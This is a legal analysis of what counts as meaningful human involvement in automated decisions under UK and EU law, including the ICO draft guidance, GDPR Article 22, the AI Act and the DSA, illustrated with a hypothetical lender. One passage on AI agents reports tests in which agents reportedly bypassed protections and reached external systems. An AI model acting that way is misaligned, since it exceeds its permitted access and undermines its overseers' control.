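The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), published its draft interpretation of the new articles on 31 March 2026. The chapter on solely automated decisions, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. A person should:

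- assess and review the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should apply these criteria "every time they make a decision about a person". The ICO rules out ad hoc spot checks because they leave some decisions without meaningful human involvement.

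The ICO's reason also applies to a properly designed sample, although a lender might argue that the words "ad hoc" do not cover one. A random sample of 2% gives a much better picture of a system's errors than an occasional look at a few files, but it still leaves out 98% of applicants, however well the lender chooses it. The law firm Burges Salmon reads the draft the same way in *Automated decision-making*, which explains that spot checks leave some decisions entirely unchecked.

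The draft also requires involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the recommendation can still change. A later audit cannot meet this requirement, even if it covers every file. The ICO calls a later review "human intervention" and warns organisations in *What are the ADM safeguards?* not to confuse it with human involvement. Intervention is a safeguard for solely automated decisions, so offering it does not stop a decision from counting as solely automated.

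Two of the ICO's examples show what counts as meaningful human involvement. In the first, a clocking-in system flags that an employee has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This decision has meaningful human involvement, although all the evidence came from a machine. In the second, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. This decision has no meaningful human involvement. The bank presumably monitors its system, as banks do with their credit models, but the ICO doesn't treat that as relevant.

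Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the draft emphasises the reviewer's capacity more than before. This is likely to cause trouble for organisations that give every decision only a brief review. The lender's 119 clerks, at one minute per file, would each need to understand how the scoring model works and where it tends to fail. The draft also tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision.

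The ICO's draft guidance describes its five criteria as non-exhaustive and introduces them with "should", although it uses "must" for the timing. The introduction to the guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), presents the text as a consultation version that will later inform a statutory code of practice. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance by the end of 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November 2026. The ICO's position on spot checks could therefore still change, but a complete reversal seems unlikely because the position follows so directly from the wording of Article 22A.

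### What organisations think they are doing

The ICO published a study of automated recruitment on the same day as the draft, having spoken with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the study's key finding that many employers who automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process. According to Chambers, these employers did not realise that they were making such decisions, or that safeguards should be in place. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* lists a lack of effective human oversight among the findings.

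The study shows how this mistake can happen but not how common it is, because it covered only about 30 employers and the ICO says only that reliance on such decisions is "likely". If software filters out most applicants before anyone sees them, those applicants receive a solely automated rejection, even if the employer interviews everyone on the shortlist in person and sincerely believes that people make its hiring decisions. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's conclusion that these decisions fall within the rules and need a greater range of safeguards.

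The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely impact, cites survey figures in which 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking, and 2% report no oversight. These figures don't show how many decisions are solely automated, because "checking" can mean anything from reading each case to sampling a few a month. An organisation that samples would say it checks outputs, but under the draft guidance most of its decisions would still be solely automated.

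The same assessment reports that 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and that many organisations label their systems "decision support". The ICO infers that true use is low because many systems retain some human involvement. This inference is hard to reconcile with the ICO's own recruitment study, in which employers underestimated how much they had automated. The "decision support" label may often be accurate, but a survey that relies on organisations' descriptions of their own systems cannot establish that.

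### California's definition

In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted a similar test independently of the GDPR. Its regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

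These conditions are close to the authority, competence and consideration of data in the 2018 guidelines. The Californian text is less explicit than the ICO's draft about timing and does not mention spot checks. But a person watching approval rates has not reviewed the output for a particular applicant, so monitoring a dashboard would probably not meet the Californian conditions either.

### Do the people who set the rules take part in every decision?

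The lender might reply that people are involved in all of its decisions, because people chose the model, selected the data and set the minimum score. When its credit committee raises the minimum from 600 to 620, it knowingly refuses every applicant whose score falls in between. If the committee had told a team of clerks to refuse those applicants, most people would say the committee had made the decision and the clerks had only carried it out. It seems odd to say that the committee no longer makes the decision once software replaces the clerks.

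The argument that human design and configuration are enough has some force, but people design and configure every automated system, so no decision would ever be solely automated and Article 22 would apply to nothing. The ICO's draft rejects the argument for design work because design happens long before any decision about a real person and cannot directly alter a specific outcome. Entering the data for a system to process is not enough either.

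The ICO's point about timing applies less well to a committee that changes the threshold at noon and so affects that afternoon's applicants. But the committee still does not take any individual applicant's data into account. It decides how to treat everyone with a score of 610, and cannot tell that one of them scored 610 only because their income was missing a digit.

The draft accepts a version of the argument for simple rules, but under the first condition, whether there is a decision at all. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the ICO's view is that a human made that decision, and the software that turns other cards away applies the rule without making a decision of its own. By contrast, a lettings platform that analyses people's rental history and payment behaviour to decide who may rent a property is making a judgement about them.

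For the lender, a rule that nobody under 18 can borrow seems similar to the payment card case. The threshold of 620 is different because, although the rule is simple, the software has to evaluate the applicant before applying it, and after SCHUFA that evaluation can be a decision in its own right. A rule to refuse anyone with an unpaid court judgment falls somewhere in between. It involves no prediction, but it depends on personal information and may have serious consequences. The ICO doesn't say how it would treat such a rule, but it points out in *What is ADM?* that a system needs neither AI nor complex algorithms to come within the provisions, so a lender could not rely on simplicity alone.

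An EU lender has even more reason to be cautious. Article 22(1) covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that it also covers processing that doesn't evaluate anyone. Recital 71 suggests the opposite, because it describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. The Court of Justice has not settled the question, but it has so far read "decision" broadly.

The intuition about the credit committee is right about responsibility, because the lender answers for its refusals whether or not anyone read them. The ICO took the same position on 8 October 2026 in a statement about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the regulator had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached external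 systems, and that it had not found anyone in breach. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) describes the statement as a strong warning. The statement was consistent with an earlier ICO report, *Data protection and privacy risks*, which said that using agents does not remove an organisation's responsibility for data processing.

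But being responsible for a decision is different from taking part in it. If responsibility were enough, every company would be involved in every decision its software made, which is effectively the argument from rule-setting again. The ICO may say more about agents in its planned code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator invited evidence until 20 November 2026 on six themes, including logging and who counts as the controller.

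### The lender's dashboard, audit and stop button

Whether a decision is solely automated depends on what happened in that case, so one system can make some decisions that are solely automated and others that are not on the same day. The table covers the lender's 10,000 daily refusals and assumes that anyone who reviews a file does so properly and has the power to change the result.

| Arrangement | Refusals a person considered in time | Refusals still solely automated |
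|---|---|---|
| Dashboard and stop button | 0 | 10,000 |
| Audit of 500 files after the letters have gone out | 0 | 10,000 |
| Spot check of 200 letters before they go out | 200 | 9,800 |
| Automatic flags that send 1,000 unusual files to credit officers | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Review of every refusal | 10,000 | 0 |

The lender's flags, search function and few credit officers gave it a good case under Article 14 of the AI Act. They can keep a decision from counting as solely automated only for the 1,000 applicants whose files reach an officer. The other applicants may benefit from a better-run system, but their refusals are still solely automated.

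Stopping the system also does not add human involvement to the decisions it has already made. When the analyst presses the stop button at 10:45, the 1,560 decisions already sent remain solely automated. Even if the lender has held the letters back, stopping a letter does not decide the application. If the lender then repairs the software and runs the applications again, the new decisions are solely automated too, but if credit officers work through the queue and decide each case, those decisions have human involvement.

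It is less clear whether holding the letters overnight, so that an officer can stop them, provides enough human involvement. Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 requires a gate, meaning a human step without which no decision goes out. The ICO's criteria may be slightly more flexible. Suppose an officer opens a file in the afternoon, considers it, agrees with the refusal and does nothing, and the letter goes out at six. The officer has assessed the case in time and could have changed the result. It would be strange if the decision counted as solely automated only because the officer didn't have to click a button. But this argument covers only the files that an officer opens and considers. Giving an officer a list of 10,000 names and a chance to object does not amount to 10,000 reviews, and the lender would need records to show which files someone had read.

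If the lender reviewed every refusal, its 40,000 daily approvals would still go unreviewed. Article 22A covers significant decisions of any kind, whereas the rules for law enforcement cover only decisions with adverse effects, according to the explanatory notes to the UK Act. An approval that creates a loan contract has a legal effect, and an applicant may have good reason to challenge the amount or the interest rate. A UK lender that pays 238 people to read its refusals would therefore still be making solely automated decisions about four applicants in five, and would have to provide the safeguards for those decisions.

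## What human involvement must remain available after a fully automated decision?

After a fully automated decision with serious effects, someone with the power to change it must normally look at the case if the person affected asks. The GDPR allows such decisions in three situations, and in all three the person should be able to obtain human intervention. The lender can therefore decide 50,000 applications a day by machine without anyone reading them first. But when a refused applicant objects, watching a dashboard isn't enough, because a person has to deal with that applicant's case.

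This makes mass automation affordable, because most people never object. For the same reason, most people never get a human.

### When full automation is lawful

Article 22(2) of the GDPR lifts the prohibition on solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and also lays down suitable measures to protect the person.
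- The person has explicitly consented.

Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, must meet further conditions.

The lender would probably rely on the contract, and would then have to show that automation is "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines from the national data protection authorities, automation is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. The lender could hire about 1,190 people to read every application, so a strict regulator might conclude that automation is merely cheaper. But the lender's position is similar to that of the employer in the guidelines who receives tens of thousands of job applications. Credit at an online checkout is an easier case, because the shopper wants an answer within a second, which no number of staff could provide.

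A lender that relies on consent doesn't have to show that the automated decision is necessary, but consent must be freely given, so an applicant who refuses needs a real alternative. For a loan, that probably means a decision by a credit officer, and the lender would still need some capacity for case-by-case review.

Where a law authorises the automation, for example to detect tax fraud, that law must provide the safeguards. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice said that these include at least human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a right to challenge the decision. It also expected measures that keep errors low, which is a task for system-level oversight such as monitoring and regular audits. The legislature can add such oversight to the individual's rights but apparently can't replace them with it.

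### What the applicant can ask for

For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Suppose the applicant whose income was recorded as €320 a month instead of €3,200 sends the lender a payslip and asks for a person to review the refusal. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer has to meet much the same standard as a person who takes part before a decision, and should also consider anything new that the applicant has sent. The reviewer sees the error and approves the loan.

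None of the lender's system-level tools could have done this for her. The analyst at the dashboard doesn't know that she has written, the stop button doesn't reverse the refusal, and she can't add her file to the weekly audit. If the lender runs her application through the software again, it will be refused again because the income figure is still wrong.

The right has limits even for people who use it. The reviewer works for the lender and need not be independent. The GDPR gives controllers a month to respond to such requests, or up to three months for complex ones, and Article 22 does not suspend the refusal in the meantime. The delay may be acceptable for a car loan, but a mortgage applicant could lose the house they hoped to buy. The lender can't charge for the review unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

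### The explanation owed to someone who wants to contest

The applicant sent the right payslip because she knew, or guessed, what had gone wrong. She would not have learned this from a letter that gave only "your score was too low" as the reason. The Court of Justice addressed this problem on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK insufficiently creditworthy. CK used the right under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR to ask for information about the logic behind the assessment, and the agency invoked trade secrecy. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act because it thought the agency had complied. The dispute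 over how much the agency had to explain then went to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because most people could not use them. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome may be enough. The Court linked this standard to Article 22(3), because people can't usefully give their view or contest a decision if they don't know how the controller reached it.

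A company also can no longer withhold information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests in the particular case. A national law can't replace this case-by-case weighing with a general exclusion of access to trade secrets.

A letter saying "We used a monthly income of €320, and with €3,200 you would have scored 680" shows our applicant the mistake. "You scored 610 and the minimum is 620" is true but doesn't help her find it. Software can probably write such letters, so the explanation doesn't itself require a human. But to comply with the judgment, the lender has to keep a record of which data and rules produced each result, and a chart of approval rates doesn't include that information.

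### Related rights in other EU laws

Three other EU laws give people rights they can invoke after a decision. The laws differ in when they apply and in whether a human has to look at the case.

| Right | When it applies | What the person can get | Human review of the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 22(3) | Significant, solely automated decision based on contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, a way to contest | Yes, on request |
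| AI Act, Art. 86 | Significant decision based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system in Annex III | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225, Art. 18(8) | Automated processing played a part in assessing creditworthiness | Explanation, a chance to give their view, review of the assessment and the decision | Yes, on request |
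| Digital Services Act, Art. 20(6) | User complains about a platform's decision on content or an account | New decision under the supervision of qualified staff | Probably, but the wording is loose |

Article 86 covers decisions "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply even if a credit officer made the final decision. It can therefore help people who fall outside the GDPR's rules because the decision about them was not solely automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, and only if the person considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

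It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The postponement of July 2026 doesn't cover the chapter that contains Article 86, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. However, the postponement does cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no "high-risk" system to explain before 2 December 2027.

The Consumer Credit Directive provides a stronger and more immediate right to human intervention. The right applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a clerk at the end of the process. The lender must also tell a refused applicant that the assessment was automated, that the applicant has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

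Member states had to apply their implementing laws from 20 November 2026, so the right should now be in force across the EU. But because the right comes from a directive, an applicant normally has to rely on the national law that implements it. If a country has missed the deadline, applicants there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

Platform workers have review rights of their own under separate legislation.

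### Supervision by qualified staff

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. If a platform removes someone's video or suspends their account, Article 20 lets them complain to the platform. Someone who reported content can also complain about the platform's response. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

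Of these rights, this one comes closest to allowing system-level oversight. Suppose a platform receives 20,000 complaints a day. Software proposes an answer to each, and ten trained employees watch the reversal rate, read a sample and adjust the system when something looks wrong. In ordinary English, the platform is deciding complaints under the supervision of qualified staff.

But the platform must also not decide complaints solely by automated means, which is how it decides those outside the sample. A recital to the DSA also expects human review where a complaint system uses automated means. The better reading is therefore that a person must take some part in each complaint, although the supervising employee need not work through it personally. The provision is looser than Article 22(3) of the GDPR because it doesn't specify what the staff must consider.

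The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities set common positions, welcomed Article 20(6) of the DSA in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). It added that the complaint procedure leaves people's GDPR rights intact. A platform could therefore comply with the DSA and still owe the user human intervention under data protection law.

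According to the draft, a content removal that significantly affects the user may count as a solely automated decision even if a moderator approves it, provided the moderator "draws strongly" on the system's recommendation. The phrase comes from the SCHUFA judgment. The EDPB applied it to a platform's own staff, which supports the view that the judgment applies beyond credit agencies.

Businesses objected to the draft. The EDPB (2026) reports that it received 33 responses, more than half from companies and business associations, and that critics questioned applying Article 22 to automated removal of illegal content, advertising and recommender systems. The final version, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026), was adopted on 17 September 2026. The guidelines now recognise content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest, for which the DSA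 supplies the "suitable measures" that Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR requires. Platforms may automate content moderation because a law authorises it and protects the people affected.

This is convenient for platforms, but it protects users less than it seems to. The EDPB's consultation report refers to Article 16(6) of the DSA, which requires hosting services to process reports of illegal content carefully and to disclose any automated means to whoever sent the report. Only Article 20 requires human involvement, and it binds online platforms but not other hosting services, such as a company that rents out web servers. If SCHUFA requires every authorising law to provide at least human intervention, the DSA meets that requirement for a platform's users only if "supervision" in Article 20(6) means that someone looks at the individual complaint. It is harder to argue that the DSA meets the requirement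 for customers of other hosting services.

### How many reviewers the lender needs

Human intervention on request takes much less staff time than reviewing every decision. Suppose the economy weakens and the lender refuses 30% of its 50,000 daily applicants instead of the usual 20%. If 5% of the 15,000 refused applicants contest the decision, the lender receives 750 requests a day. Each takes perhaps 30 minutes, since the reviewer has to read the file, look at new documents and write a reply. The lender would need 375 hours of review a day, or about 54 reviewers working seven hours each.

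Reading all 15,000 refusals before they went out, at ten minutes each, would take about 358 people. The lender saves roughly 300 salaries by reviewing a refusal only when the applicant asks, even though each review takes three times as long.

The estimate depends heavily on how many people contest:

| Share of refused applicants who contest | Requests a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 11 |
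| 5% | 750 | 54 |
| 20% | 3,000 | 215 |

These rates are invented, but they show why a lender has an incentive to discourage requests for human review. A lender that puts a "talk to a person" button at the top of every refusal letter may need four times as many reviewers as one that mentions the right in a footnote. A lender can also save money by making the form long or the reply slow. A regulator that checks only how quickly the lender handles requests would miss this, because a lender that receives fewer requests can handle them quickly.

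### People who never ask

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 100 people in a day. If they contest at the average rate of 5%, only five of them reach a reviewer. People with a good case may be more likely to contest, but even if they do so at four times the average rate, no one would review the other 80 refusals. Some applicants don't contest because they assume the bank is right, or because they lack the time or confidence to argue. Others borrow elsewhere at a higher rate instead.

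Many applicants may not know that they can ask for human intervention. A controller that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so, explain the logic involved and describe the likely consequences. But as the EDPB notes, the GDPR requires such information when the controller obtains the data. The lender's applicants therefore get it before they apply, in a privacy notice they probably don't read, rather than in the refusal letter.

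Newer laws do more to inform people. The Consumer Credit Directive requires a lender to mention the right when it refuses someone. Under the DSA, a hosting service that removes content must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means and how to seek redress. Neither law helps a person who doesn't notice that a decision was made. The EDPB doesn't rule out that a recommender system's selection of what to show someone could be a decision under Article 22, particularly if it has serious consequences. But a person who is never shown the advertisement for a suitable job receives no refusal to contest.

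A successful request can help other people only if the lender follows it up. When the reviewer finds the missing digit, the lender can search for other files with the same fault and decide them again. Article 22(3) doesn't require this search, but the GDPR's separate duty to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data probably does, at least once the lender knows that its software is misreading payslips. System-level oversight is useful here because it lets the lender use one person's complaint to correct the same error for the other 99.

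Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post by a compliance software company, reports that the EDPB has chosen automated decisions in hiring for its joint enforcement action in 2027. The company expects regulators to check whether human review is real, whether the Article 22 safeguards exist and whether candidates can obtain their data. Hiring is a sensible place to start, since a rejected candidate often can't tell whether a person or a filter turned them down.

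### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rules on when full automation is allowed. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A separate part of the package, on AI, led to the postponement of July 2026.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Under that wording, Article 22 would no longer have begun with a right "not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, but would have stated that they are permitted only in the three situations it already lists. This change might have mattered less than it seems, since the Court of Justice already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

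The change to the contract exception was more important. A decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A new recital stated that a controller could automate a decision even if a human could also take it. Where several automated methods worked equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive one. The lender's ability to hire 1,190 people would therefore no longer have counted against automation.

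The proposal would have made full automation easier to justify, but it did not change Article 22(3), so applicants would have kept their right to human intervention afterwards. Weakening the necessity test would have most affected people who don't use that right, because the test is one of their few protections against a decision that nobody reads.

The Council Presidency dropped the amendment in the first round of negotiations among the member states' governments. Its February 2026 text deleted both the new Article 22 and the recital, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. EDRi welcomed the deletion because the new wording could have made it easier to justify automated decisions in contractual settings, and it urged negotiators not to reopen the article.

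The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The deletion probably remains in the agreed text. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White describes the text's main changes to the GDPR, including those on sensitive data and AI training, and does not mention Article 22. This is only indirect evidence, because a news report can't cover all of a text that runs to 179 pages (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

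The European Parliament had no position when Rijo wrote on 25 October. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that its political camps were still far apart on the data package earlier that month. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, cites a forecast that Parliament will settle its position in February 2027 and warns that any line of the text can change until the institutions agree. Parliament could still revive the Commission's wording in the final negotiations. For now, an EU lender that relies on the contract exception must justify its automation under the existing necessity test.

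## Does meeting the AI Act's oversight duty also meet data protection law?

Complying with the AI Act's oversight duty does not by itself satisfy data protection law. The lender can have everything Article 14 requires and still make thousands of solely automated decisions a day. Those decisions can be lawful only if one of the GDPR's exceptions covers them and the lender offers the safeguards that go with it.

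Article 2(7) of the AI Act provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from a few narrow rules on using personal data, for example to detect bias. According to Recital 10, people keep all their rights under data protection law, including those on solely automated decisions, and the AI Act's rules should make these rights easier to exercise. A lender therefore can't argue that the AI Act, as the newer and more detailed law on AI, has displaced Article 22 of the GDPR. Following a harmonised European standard on human oversight wouldn't establish compliance with Article 22 either, because the legal presumption that comes with such a standard covers only the AI Act's requirements.

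### Who owes what to whom

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Provider (design) and deployer (operation) | Controller, normally the deployer |
| Who can insist on it | Public authorities | The person affected, and data protection authorities |
| What triggers it | A high-risk purpose, even if a person makes the final decision | A solely automated decision with a significant effect, even if the software is not AI |
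| When it arises | Before the system goes on the market, and throughout its use | Before each decision takes effect, and again if the person contests it |
| What a breach gives the person | A complaint to the authority | A complaint, a court action against the controller, and compensation for damage |

These differences come from two traditions of regulation. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a chart of the overlaps between the two laws, describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR protects those rights directly. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation bias in the AI Act* why the two traditions fit together badly. Product safety law treats harm as measurable and accepts risk below a certain baseline, while in fundamental rights law the aim is to give each person the greatest proportionate protection. If the lender's system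 wrongly refuses 100 of its 50,000 daily applicants, a product safety engineer might well accept the 0.2% error rate, but each of those 100 people has still been harmed.

Either duty can arise without the other. An AI system used as a safety component in a power grid needs human oversight under Article 14 even if it processes no personal data. A bank's fraud software is probably outside the high-risk category, but if it closes a customer's account by itself, Article 22 may well apply.

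Laux and Ruschemeier identify a gap in the AI Act. A provider may conclude from its own assessment that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for example because it only checks work that a person has already completed. Automation bias may still lead that person to defer to the check, and Article 14 offers no protection because it covers only high-risk systems. But Article 6(3) limits this gap by keeping any system in the Annex III areas high-risk if it profiles people. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so the lender can't avoid Article 14 this way.

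The two laws offer different remedies to the applicant whose income was missing a digit. She can report poor oversight to the authority that enforces the AI Act, which for a bank is normally its financial supervisor. The authority can fine the lender up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to her, and the Act gives her no right to compensation or a new decision. Under the GDPR, she can sue the lender herself. If the refusal forced her to borrow €10,000 elsewhere at 9% instead of 6%, she can claim the extra interest, about €300 in the first year, by proving that a breach of the GDPR caused the loss.

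Data protection authorities can also act against the system as a whole. The EDPB lists reprimands, orders and bans among their corrective powers. Its September 2026 draft guidelines on fines contain a strong presumption that an intentional or negligent infringement leads to a fine unless it is minor. A lender that breached Article 22 because it thought AI Act compliance was enough would probably struggle to show that it had taken care, because recital 10 is so clear.

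### Can a compliant system still make solely automated decisions?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even when the AI Act's oversight duty is met. They rely on the SCHUFA judgment, in which, as they read it, the Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan and at whether the automated score was decisive for the result. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are narrower and cover how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises its staff. An overseer can have the right training, sufficient authority and a good awareness of automation bias while the score still determines who gets a loan.

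This conclusion is correct for system-level oversight, and it doesn't depend on SCHUFA, because the lender sends most refusals without anyone considering them.

The argument is easier to dispute when a trained officer reads every file. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA applies even if the responsible person has both formal and substantive power to decide. The EDPB has extended the judgment to a company's own staff, but the Court has not yet done so.

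EU regulators once seemed more optimistic about the overlap. In a 2021 joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, which Laux and Ruschemeier cite, the EDPB and the EDPS said that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. That is true of some arrangements. If the lender oversees its system by having competent officers decide each case, those officers can help it meet both laws. But the opinion came two years before SCHUFA, and it doesn't follow that every form of oversight allowed by Article 14 ensures respect for Article 22.

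A company can comply with the AI Act's rule on automation bias and still make solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 of the Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that the measures must work and that a warning in the manual is not enough, but even good training only makes over-reliance less likely. The Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls several of its causes, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should have to address it too. Under Article 22, it doesn't matter which company caused the problem. If the lender's clerks have all completed training on automation bias and still approve refusals without reading them, the refusals are solely automated.

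Complying with the AI Act can still produce useful evidence for a dispute about Article 22, but that evidence may help the applicant rather than the lender. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. They suggest that experts could examine the time stamps of oversight decisions for signs of inattention, so the AI Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping could make proof easier. A log showing that a clerk approved 60 refusals in four minutes would be strong evidence for an applicant.

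Suppose the clerk was careless partly because the vendor had designed the screen badly, with a large green "confirm" button and the applicant's documents three clicks away. The vendor may have breached Article 14, but the applicant's claim under Article 22 would normally be against the lender. The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the two companies, but Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that this does not make them joint controllers without a specific contractual arrangement, because a company that only supplies a system has no influence over how its customers process personal data. The lender would have to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract. A vendor that calculates scores itself and sells them to lenders is in a position much closer to SCHUFA's.

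### Human intervention as a matter of accountability

In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2023), Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul De Hert treat human intervention mainly as part of the controller's accountability and only secondarily as a right of the individual. In their view, intervention fails unless the organisation builds proper governance around it.

Much of this fits the GDPR well. Because the Court reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition, a lender has to organise its process correctly before anyone complains. The GDPR also requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, so a lender that claims its officers consider each case should have records to prove it.

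The point about governance is also persuasive, because complying with the AI Act can make the individual right work better. Suppose the lender employs 54 people to review contested refusals but shows them only the applicant's score and the minimum score. An applicant who sent a payslip would get a human reviewer, but the reviewer couldn't tell that the software had recorded €320 instead of €3,200. Reviewers need access to the original documents, an explanation of the score, enough time, and permission to disagree. Somebody at the lender also has to notice if they uphold every refusal. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover organisational matters of this kind.

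But governance can't replace the applicant's right under Article 22(3) to obtain human intervention, which she can enforce in court. If accountability were enough, a lender with excellent policies and quarterly audits could answer her request by sending her a description of them. Lazcoz and De Hert's emphasis on the controller is better read as an account of what a lender must have in place before it can give her a meaningful review.

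Their position is therefore compatible with Laux and Ruschemeier's. An automated decision is still automated when it is well governed, and a human reviewer may achieve very little without good governance. A regulator could miss a serious failure if it inspected only the lender's policies or only its replies to applicants.

### Better protection is not the same as compliance

Baum and Laux claim that well-designed corrective oversight may protect people better than a person who approves everything. This claim is about results, but it is easy to mistake for the legal claim that such oversight satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR.

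The claim about results is plausible, partly because a person who approves each decision may have no independent view of it. Baum and Laux separate whether a decision needs a human from how that human forms a judgement. In what they call complementary intelligence, the person assesses the case separately from the machine, and the two results are then combined. In hybrid intelligence, the person forms a judgement through the machine, like a surgeon who sees a patient's organs through a digital overlay. A clerk who sees a score and a summary before opening the file may be closer to the surgeon, even though the clerk must approve every letter. An analyst who compares the incomes in the system with the original payslips has an independent source of information, even though the system can run without the analyst.

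Some faults are also visible only across many cases. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A recruiter who read the files one by one might find every rejection reasonable and never notice the gap. An overseer who notices it still has to judge what it means. With so few candidates, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law doesn't treat the provider's 80% threshold as decisive.

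Better results don't settle the legal question. For example, suppose two lenders each have a system that proposes 10,000 refusals a day, 300 of them wrong. At Lender A, officers properly consider every refusal before it goes out. They catch half the errors but miss the rest, because a misread payslip looks like a genuine low income on their screens. At Lender B, nobody reads individual applications. A team tests the software against bank statements during the day, finds the fault, repairs it and reruns the affected applications before the letters go out.

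| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals proposed | 300 | 300 |
| Wrongful refusals corrected in time | 150 | 240 |
| Wrongful refusals sent | 150 | 60 |
| All refusals sent | 9,850 | 9,760 |
| Refusals sent that are solely automated | 0 | 9,760 |

Lender A makes more than twice as many mistakes as Lender B, so Lender B protects its applicants better by this measure. A person took part in each of Lender A's mistakes, but all of Lender B's refusals are solely automated. Under Article 22, whether a refusal is solely automated depends on how the lender reached it, not on whether it is correct.

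Showing that good monitoring beats a clerk who approves by reflex wouldn't help Lender B, because the clerk's decisions are solely automated too.

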